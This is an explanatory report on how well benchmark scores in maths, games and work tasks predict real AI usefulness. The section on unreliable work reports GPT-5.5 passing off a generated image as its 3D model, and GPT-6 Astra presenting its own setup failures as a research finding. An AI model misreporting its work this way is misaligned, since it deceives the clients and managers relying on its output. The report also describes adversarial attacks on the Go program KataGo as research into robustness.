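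Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, although Astra led by ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4. None of the work was good enough to use without revision. Epoch AI tested six models again after the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even these two, which had the highest general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

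Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Leaving out tasks AI has mastered makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is.

Which model is most useful also depends on the kind of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval includes too much work from industries where AI has little effect. Their benchmark focuses on fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, finance, biology and AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering, so a bank and a software company could reasonably choose different models from the same results.

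All of these comparisons are between one test and another. To find out how well test scores predict usefulness, researchers would need to compare the scores with what people gain from each model, such as hours saved or money earned. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to correlate with real usefulness, but they do not measure how strongly.

### What happened to programmers' output

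Programming offers the best measurements of what people gain from AI. In METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, experienced developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Leading models already matched top students on the AIME mathematics contest by then, though the developers may not have been using them.

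METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI this time, and the 47 new developers were 4% faster. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

The real speed-up was probably larger, because developers' reluctance to work without AI skewed the experiment. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said that they had held back some tasks for this reason. One developer reported avoiding any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

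TFD (2026) reanalysed the trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers kept many tasks of that kind out of the trial, so a complete sample would probably have shown more than 6%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models do speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer show by how much.

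Even when AI makes coding much faster, a team may not finish many more releases. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, it takes 20 hours, but planning, review and testing still take 60. The release now takes 80 hours, so the team can produce only 25% more releases.

Counting code changes would not reliably measure the gain either. If a firm ordered its developers to double the number of changes, they could split each large change into two small ones without doing more useful work.

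### Why good scores do not guarantee useful work

Mathematics problems are precisely defined, while much paid work begins with a vague request. In Epoch AI's test, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer produced a simple one. The designer understood something about good charts that nobody had written down as a rule.

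Irrelevant details misled models even in school word problems, and office computers are full of irrelevant material, such as old drafts and files about other clients. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, deliberately includes such material. Its tasks take people about two hours, much less than those in GDPval, yet the best model in February 2026 completed only 30%. The score was low partly because the developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

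Long tasks can fail because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't correct its mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. But the Remote Labor Index results don't fit this explanation well. On its varied projects, the kind of task mattered more than its length. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They couldn't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art jobs that take people a long time.

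The main problem with unreliable work is that someone has to check it. For one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, supposedly of its 3D model of a bathroom. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual model was crude and misshapen. A client could discover this only by opening the 3D file. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who read only the report might have believed it.

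AI saves time on a task, on average, when

*p* × *T* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that its work is acceptable, *T* is the time a person would need to do the task, and *c* is the time spent giving instructions and checking the result. If a report takes eight hours to write and four hours to check, AI has to get it right more than half the time. If checking takes only ten minutes, a success rate of about 2% is enough. (This assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the check catches every error.) Mathematics, particularly when the proof is in Lean, has unusually low checking costs. The same level of reliability can therefore make a model valuable to a mathematician and useless to an accountant.

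Partial success can also earn a good score without saving much work. A model that meets 65% of the requirements for a report may have met the easy ones, leaving the slowest parts to a person. Epoch AI's models, for example, could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

### Failures of the model and delays in adoption

Only some of these problems count against benchmarks as a measure of useful intelligence. If a model does poor work even when given a suitable task and the right tools, its high mathematics score has overstated its usefulness. But the score may still be a good measure of the model if it can do good work and nobody asks it to, or if the result waits three weeks for approval.

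Slow adoption cannot explain the failures on the Remote Labor Index or on Epoch AI's tasks, because the testers gave the work directly to the models. The design of the tests may explain some of them, however. Models taking the Remote Labor Index cannot ask about unclear instructions, as a freelancer could ask a client. When a model working in a company lacks context, the problem is also only partly a limitation of the model, because the company can give it access to the necessary files. Still, a good worker would notice that something was missing and ask for it.

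If AI speeds up coding but the team releases little more software, the gap is harder to attribute to the model. Even perfect code has to be part of a product, and someone has to decide that the product is ready. Downloads also depend on customers, who may not want more software, however good it is. But if developers spend much of the saved time correcting AI-written code, that part of the gap reflects the model's ability.

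Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A mathematician can start using it without asking anyone, which may be one reason acknowledgements of AI in mathematics papers rose so quickly. But a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes, so the same model may take years to have much effect there.

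Organisations may also wait to use a model until it is reliable enough to need little checking. Epoch AI began to automate part of its chart-making when Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try. A small improvement that takes a model past that point can change how people work more than a much larger one that still leaves someone to check and repair everything the model produces.

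## What did superhuman game-playing show about general intelligence?

How much skill at a game shows about a system's general intelligence depends on how the system acquired that skill. Programs built to play chess or Go could beat any human but do almost nothing else, so their mastery was weak evidence of general intelligence, though the methods behind some of them proved useful in other fields. Language models that are good at chess puzzles tend to be good at other work too.

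### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Researchers once hoped that building a chess champion would reveal how thinking works. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involved reasoning, search, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. If a machine needed all of these to play well, building a champion would mean building much of a mind.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without most of the abilities on Newell's list. Programs like it score each position with a formula that people have written and tuned, using factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. They search a huge number of possible continuations for one that leads to a high score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that the project taught researchers how to build a chess program and little, if anything,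 about human thought.

Go was harder because nobody could write a good formula for scoring its positions. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, programs had to learn how to score them for themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. In 2017 AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

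### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random parameters, so at first it plays at random.

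Before each move, AlphaZero tries out many continuations in a tree search. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has not yet explored much. The moves it ends up exploring most are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked at what happens next. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way, and training then adjusts the network to reduce

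loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub> + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the actual result of the game and *v* is the network's prediction. If the network predicted 0.2 and won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up. In the second term, *π*<sub>*a*</sub> is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is the probability that the network gave it. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search shares. The last term discourages very large parameters. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network a better example to learn from.

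AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search towards promising moves.

AlphaZero used the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, for chess, shogi and Go. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the network that beat the chess program Stockfish could not play Go. *Learning to Play* describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, but "general" applies only to the training method.

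### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that we can safely assume a person who plays chess very well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have learned it with general abilities that would have let them learn many other things. The assumption fails for a machine that acquires its skill without such abilities.

Chollet describes two ways a system can gain skill without intelligence. The first is built-in knowledge. When an engineer works out how to solve a puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program's skill comes from the engineer's intelligence, and the program itself has none.

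The second is practice data. A program could play a video game from a table of millions of situations, each listed with the right action, by finding the situation most like the current one and copying its action. With enough entries it could play almost any video game well, but adding entries for one game would never help it with another. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. According to Chollet, players below championship level found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. It also played only a restricted version, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

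Instead of skill, Chollet proposes looking at generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes these levels:

| Level of generalisation | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
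| Broad | Many related tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | A person |

AlphaZero faces new positions in almost every game it plays, so it has local generalisation, but it cannot take up a different game. If a program handles a situation only because its developer foresaw it, the program has not generalised in the sense that interests Chollet.

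### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet formally defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a given range of tasks. A system rates as more intelligent if it reaches the same level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, or on tests that differ more from what it practiced.

Suppose two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first learned far more efficiently, unless its developer wrote the best strategy into it. If the test deals the same hands as the practice games, neither program deserves much credit, because either one could have memorised what to do.

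The definition is hard to apply exactly. It measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it, and no general procedure can find that length. It is also hard to determine how much relevant experience a language model trained on much of the internet had before the test.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether Chollet's definition captures everything people mean by the word. An experienced doctor who learns slowly may still make excellent diagnoses, which are what patients care about. Chollet accepts that a test of skill is appropriate when the skill is all one wants. Skill and the ability to learn both matter for useful intelligence. Skill at many kinds of work is valuable however a system acquired it, but useful intelligence also includes work that nobody prepared the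 system for, and only an ability to learn helps with that.

### How amateurs' tricks beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo, a freely available Go program, trains much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat it. This adversary trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to the network's output for any position. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

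The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, with KataGo searching about 4,000 positions before each move. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet it loses to human amateurs, because it does not play good Go. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before the capture, often until the last move.

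A person can use the same trick. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then won almost no games, but a new version of the adversary, after further training, won 47% of games with a slightly different form of the trick.

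Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More practice against the trick.** A new adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even though KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, at a much lower search setting, with an unrelated trick that involved KataGo giving away two stones.
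- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo could beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a newly trained one won 81% of games at a low search setting, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers trained a professional-level Go program on another network design, and it fell for the ring trick too.

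The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, and few opponents would use months of computing time to look for one weakness. KataGo still beats human professionals who play normally. But the failures show that its skill differs from a person's. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach beginners to avoid the trick, while KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to small variations on it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against a copy of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

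### Atari programs that failed at easier games

Atari video games were another standard test of game-playing AI, and by 2020 programs had beaten the human benchmark in all 57 of the games usually used. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested programs trained on the original games on slightly altered versions, most of them easier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one altered version all the cars have stopped.

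About 130 people, not chosen for skill at games, practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried the altered one. They did better on the altered version in 13 of 15 games. The programs had each trained on 200 million frames, or about 900 hours of play, but they did much worse on most of the altered games. Even IMPALA, the most adaptable of the standard programs, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15.

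Programs can score highly at Pong without learning to track the ball. The player moves a paddle up and down to return the ball, and the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball's height. Programs learned to judge where the ball was by looking at the opponent's paddle. When researchers made that paddle stay still after each shot, the programs started to miss, although the ball behaved exactly as before.

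The comparison favours people in one respect, because they arrived with years of experience of moving objects and the programs began with none. Programs that received a list of the objects on the screen and chose actions with simple decision rules lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games, but they still adapted less well than people. IMPALA remained above the human benchmark on average even after its losses, so the paper's title overstates its results.

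### Does chess make people cleverer?

Good chess players tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, so many schools have hoped that chess lessons would improve children's other work. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed the early studies in 2016 and found modest gains in mathematics and other skills. But most of these studies compared chess pupils with children who had no extra activity, so the gains might have come from the attention or novelty that came with the lessons.

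John Jerrim and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 100 English primary schools. Pupils in half the schools had 30 hours of chess lessons. A year after the lessons ended, they were no better at mathematics than pupils in the other schools.

Chess skill can be a reasonable sign of intelligence in people even if learning chess does little to increase it, because people who already learn quickly are more likely to become strong players.

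### The methods went further than the programs

In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games, but in 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor used AlphaZero's method to find faster ways to multiply matrices. It treated the problem as a game in which each move is one step of the calculation and shorter solutions score higher. AlphaProof later applied the method to formal proofs.

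Both systems combined search and practice, as the game-playing programs had, but neither used a network that had learned chess or Go. Combining search and practice works wherever a computer can generate many attempts and check the results. Researchers could apply the method to a new field because they understood why it worked.

Superhuman game-playing programs did not themselves become generally intelligent, but the work on them advanced AI research. A breakthrough in one narrow field can speed up progress in others if the technique is general. AlphaZero was therefore more important than its chess network's abilities suggested, even though that network never became capable of scientific work.

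### Language models that play games

A language model's skill at chess is more informative, because it usually does not come from training on chess alone. Epoch AI's benchmarks include chess puzzles, in which the model must find the best move in a given position. When 27 benchmarks are grouped by how similarly models score on them, the chess puzzles belong to the same group as tests of practical work such as GDPval, SWE-bench Verified and APEX-Agents. Three methods of grouping gave this result, although many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common.

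One possible reason is that chess and office work both require a model to think several steps ahead. Another is that newer models are better at nearly everything, including these two tasks. Either way, chess puzzles, like mathematics problems, are a fair guide to a language model's overall level for now, because both reflect the general capability factor. AlphaZero would probably outscore every language model on the puzzles, but we couldn't tell from its score whether it could repair software.

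Playing games can also improve a language model's other abilities. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes models that learned by playing simple games against themselves, including Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. If there are three chips in the pot and it costs one more to stay in, a player should stay in when the chance of winning is above one in four. A model that repeatedly works this out gets practice in probability.

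Training on several games raised scores on tests of mathematics and other reasoning by up to 10.5%. It helped more than supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 records of expert play, which suggests that the models benefited from finding strategies themselves. *SPIRAL* attributes the gains to habits useful in both games and reasoning tests, such as dividing a problem into cases and calculating expected values.

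Some of the improvement may have come from the models making better use of abilities they already had, as happened in several of the experiments with training on mathematics. The 10.5% is also the largest gain rather than a typical one. But the result is very different from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero began with random parameters and had no other abilities that learning chess could improve, while these models had already been trained on a vast amount of text and could apply a habit from poker to a question about probability.

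### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses unfamiliar games to test how efficiently AI learns. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and their designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games. The Foundation keeps most of the games secret so that developers can't train on them.

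The score for a completed level is

level score = (actions a person needs / actions the AI takes)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25%, and if it takes 100, it would score 1%. This penalises a program that finds the answer by trying everything. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones. For each game, at least two of ten members of the public completed every level on their first attempt.

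When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and three rival models scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Four months later, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored low, although it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem about networks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of the problem to the test's setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and let the model condense its record of a long game, the score tripled. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

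GPT-6 Astra then made a much larger advance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that it scored 62.7% on the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserved its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. As it played, it wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100% on the adapted one.

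*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the gap between Astra's two scores to the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The harness clearly mattered, but it contained no strategies for the games. It let the model remember its reasoning between moves, as a person can. Developers who use OpenAI's models can turn on the same settings. In an earlier test, a harness with a hand-designed strategy raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. A higher score from preserving a model's memory is much better evidence of general learning than one from supplying a strategy that works only on certain games.

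### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores leave open

Preparation is harder to rule out. The Foundation believes that leading models had absorbed a lot of material from its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. In one case, Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' number-to-colour code, which was not in the prompt. A company could create thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to know how much practice of this kind it had. The secret games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much such practice would help.

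*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like these might measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Even efficient learning on them may therefore not extend to other tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called Astra's result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but expected it to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees supports that expectation. The games reset cleanly, respond at once and make it obvious when the player has won, unlike most office work.

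The rise from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months is still strong evidence against the older view that AI can only repeat what it has practised. AlphaZero needed hours of training on thousands of chips to learn a game whose rules it had been given, whereas Astra works out the rules of a new game while playing it, with no change to its parameters.

### How the system came by the skill

Three hypothetical systems each solve 90% of a set of chess puzzles. The first searches millions of positions using a formula that grandmasters helped to write. The second is a language model whose general training data included text about chess, but which had no special training in the game. The third had never encountered chess until someone explained the rules an hour ago. Anyone who only wants the puzzles solved can choose the cheapest. But the first system's score gives no reason to expect skill at anything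 else, while the second is probably good at many other things, and the third could probably learn another game within hours.

A score is evidence of general ability only to the extent that the system used general abilities to earn it. To judge this, one needs to know three things the score does not show: how much the system practised the task, how much its developers built in, and how different the test was from the practice.

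*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 competition entry built around a compressed open model running on a single graphics card. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup. The tests were run under different conditions, but even under identical conditions the higher score would not show that the smaller model is the better general learner, because Frieder designed the entry's method of play for these games. Its agents test guesses about the rules in short bursts and record what they find. They learned each new game by themselves, but a person had already worked out how to learn games of this type. Another specially built system won the competition with 72.56%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

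Outsiders can learn something about a system by changing its task, even when its developers do not disclose how they trained it. Blüml and colleagues discovered this way that the Atari programs were not tracking the ball, and they did not need to know what the programs had learned. A tester could do the same with chess by changing how the knight moves and explaining the new rule in a sentence. A strong human player would play a little worse for a few games, but a network that had learned only standard chess would probably keep misjudging positions until it was retrained.

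## Is mathematics, for AI, closer to a board game or to general work?

Proving an already stated theorem is much like playing a board game, because the rules are fixed, a computer can check the result and failed attempts do no harm. Deciding what to prove, and inventing the concepts to prove it with, is more like other skilled work. A narrow system can therefore get a high mathematics score, just as a narrow program can win at chess. A high score is better evidence of general ability when a general model gets it by writing in ordinary language.

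### Six features compared

Go suited AI for several reasons, and mathematics shares only some of them:

| Feature | Go | Mathematics | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes for proofs, but mathematicians also invent new concepts | Some, along with many unwritten expectations |
| Automatic checking | Always | For numerical answers and proofs in Lean | Rarely |
| Endless practice | Yes, through self-play | Yes, given a large supply of problems | No, because realistic feedback is slow and expensive |
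| Free retries | Yes, in training | Yes | Often not |
| Choice of what to work on | None | None in a contest, a great deal in research | Usually some |
| Ordinary language | Not needed | Not needed in Lean, needed in most papers | Nearly always needed |

The rules of proof are as strict as those of Go, but they allow far more moves. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while the next step of a proof can introduce any number, shape or intermediate claim. For example, to prove that there is always a prime number larger than *n*, one can take a prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of all the whole numbers up to *n*. Dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n* leaves a remainder of 1, so the prime factor must be larger than *n*. The number *n*! + 1 does not appear in the original statement, so the prover has to think of it. A program cannot try every such idea,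 so it needs a network to suggest promising ones.

Practice is also harder to arrange in mathematics than in Go. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so self-play supplies all the practice a program needs, whereas mathematics has no single starting position. To train AlphaProof, its 2024 system for formal proofs, Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million statements in Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain that the translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. In general work, a garbled account of what a customer wants offers no such practice, because nobody can tell what a correct response would be.

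An unreliable model can be useful if it can retry without penalty. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 300 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and Lean can pick out the valid proof. A lawyer, by contrast, cannot send a client 300 contracts in the hope that one is right. A model can also try hundreds of different problems and keep the few it solves. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI is very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, a job that people find tedious.

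### Choosing problems and building theories

People posed the questions that AI's famous mathematical results of 2026 answered. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that people gave OpenAI's systems both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Choosing questions is a large part of a research mathematician's job, and the systems did not do it, just as a Go program does not choose its game.

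Another part is building theories, or inventing definitions and methods that make a whole group of problems easier. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes one of his two best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. But the creative work behind the paper containing it exhausted him so much that he never submitted the paper to a journal. A benchmark that supplied his definitions and tested only the proof would have covered the easy part of his work.

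No program can check whether a definition is good. Mathematicians find out over several years, as they see how many new results it leads to. In this respect, inventing a theory is more like making a business decision than playing Go. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own system. They write that contest problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, while research keeps adding new ones, and they regard mathematical taste as an open research question.

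AI has made some progress in coming up with problems. In 2025 Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's olympiad model, said that models were good at solving problems but that posing them was still a challenge. By April 2026 his colleague Sébastien Bubeck was saying that OpenAI's models produced such good questions that people thought of writing papers about them. This is weaker evidence than a proof checked in Lean, because it is a researcher's opinion of his own company's models.

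### AlphaProof's one-player game

AlphaProof treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is a list of what is known and what remains to be proved, and a move is one step written in Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests promising moves and estimates how many are still needed. A tree search then explores them, much as AlphaZero's search explores moves in chess. Shorter proofs score higher:

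score = −(number of steps in the longest branch of the proof)

A proof branches when a step divides the problem into parts that must all be proved. If one part takes 3 more steps and the other takes 8, the score from that point is −8. Dividing the problem into parts of 5 and 6 steps would score −6, although the total work is the same. The rule therefore encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

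Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof learned from human work before it began to practise. It trained first on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written, and then practised on the 80 million statements. For the hardest problems, it also generated simpler or more general versions of the problem and trained on those. It solved 33% of past olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 58% with 500 chip-days of extra training per problem.

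At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each. A separate program handled geometry. When a problem required finding an answer before proving it, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones before proving the right one. AlphaProof could not read the exam paper, so people translated the problems into Lean, and it could produce only steps in Lean. Its success was therefore weak evidence of ability at anything else, as AlphaZero's victories had been.

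### The general models of 2025

The Google and OpenAI models that reached gold-medal standard a year later read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Someone could ask a model of this kind, without redesigning it, to draft a contract or plan an experiment. The models also had no proof checker during the exam, so they had to judge their own arguments. OpenAI's model gave no answer to the one problem it could not solve, rather than invent a proof.

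OpenAI's team chose this approach deliberately. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown says he had spent years building systems that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, and did not want to build another that could do only one task. Alex Wei says the team avoided Lean because people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise. Sheryl Hsu says nothing in the system was "very bespoke" to the olympiad.

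However, a general method can produce a specialist, as AlphaZero's did for each game. Judging how general the olympiad models were requires knowing how much of their training was specialised, and the companies disclosed only part of this. Luong and Lockhart report that Google gave its model extra training on theorem-proving data, selected good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints about olympiad questions. The standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5% on the same exam, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* (2025), so the special version's training and extra thinking time made a large difference.

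The hints and olympiad solutions may have mattered little. Google's Vinay Ramasesh said that a version without olympiad problems or special instructions got the same score, and OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin said that OpenAI had used no olympiad-specific context. But neither statement rules out extensive practice on other proofs, and OpenAI did not publish its training data. The medals showed that a general model can learn to write excellent proofs, but they leave open whether it needs specialised practice to do so and whether that practice makes it better at other work.

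### Does a long proof require general abilities?

Bubeck and Ernest Ryu, a mathematician who now works at OpenAI, argue in OpenAI's podcast *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026) that advanced mathematics requires abilities that any general system would need. A hard theorem can take weeks or years of thought, and one wrong step invalidates the whole argument. A model that succeeds must therefore stay consistent for a long time and correct its own mistakes. Bubeck hopes that models will carry these habits into other fields, and compares this with teaching people mathematics so that they learn to think logically.

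Self-correction can greatly improve a model's chance of producing a valid long proof. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, its chance of a valid proof is less than one in 20,000. If it finds and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance is about 90%. Self-correction would also help with a long computer program or a company's accounts.

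The argument is more convincing about what mathematics requires than about what carries over to other work. Bubeck presents the carry-over as a hope, and in the experiments that trained models on mathematics, gains elsewhere were modest and unreliable. Checking a proof also differs from checking most other work, because everything needed to find a mistake is in the proof itself or in known mathematics. A sales forecast can be consistent and still assume that a customer will renew a contract she has already decided to cancel, and rereading the forecast would not reveal the error.

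Bubeck also said that OpenAI's training methods were general and that he expected similar progress in all the sciences. He thought that within a year or two, models could do more or less everything human researchers do. Eight months into that period, his optimism about mathematics looks justified, but the evidence outside mathematics is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games supports his view, but even GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees, whose work includes research.

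### Will easily checked fields advance first?

Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, expected AI to advance faster in mathematics than in other work. He argued that for several years AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most office jobs. He used "vastly superhuman" to mean that AI could take any question a human mathematician could settle in ten years and produce a formal proof or disproof within hours.

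His main reason was that superhuman AI has usually required little research effort in fields where a computer can easily check performance, such as board games and video games. To go beyond human mathematicians, he thought, developers would need a way to generate suitable problems automatically and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language, both of which seemed feasible. Little office work can be checked so easily. An AI learning to run a business may need months of feedback from real customers, and Hilton thought setting up this kind of training could delay progress by two to five years or more.

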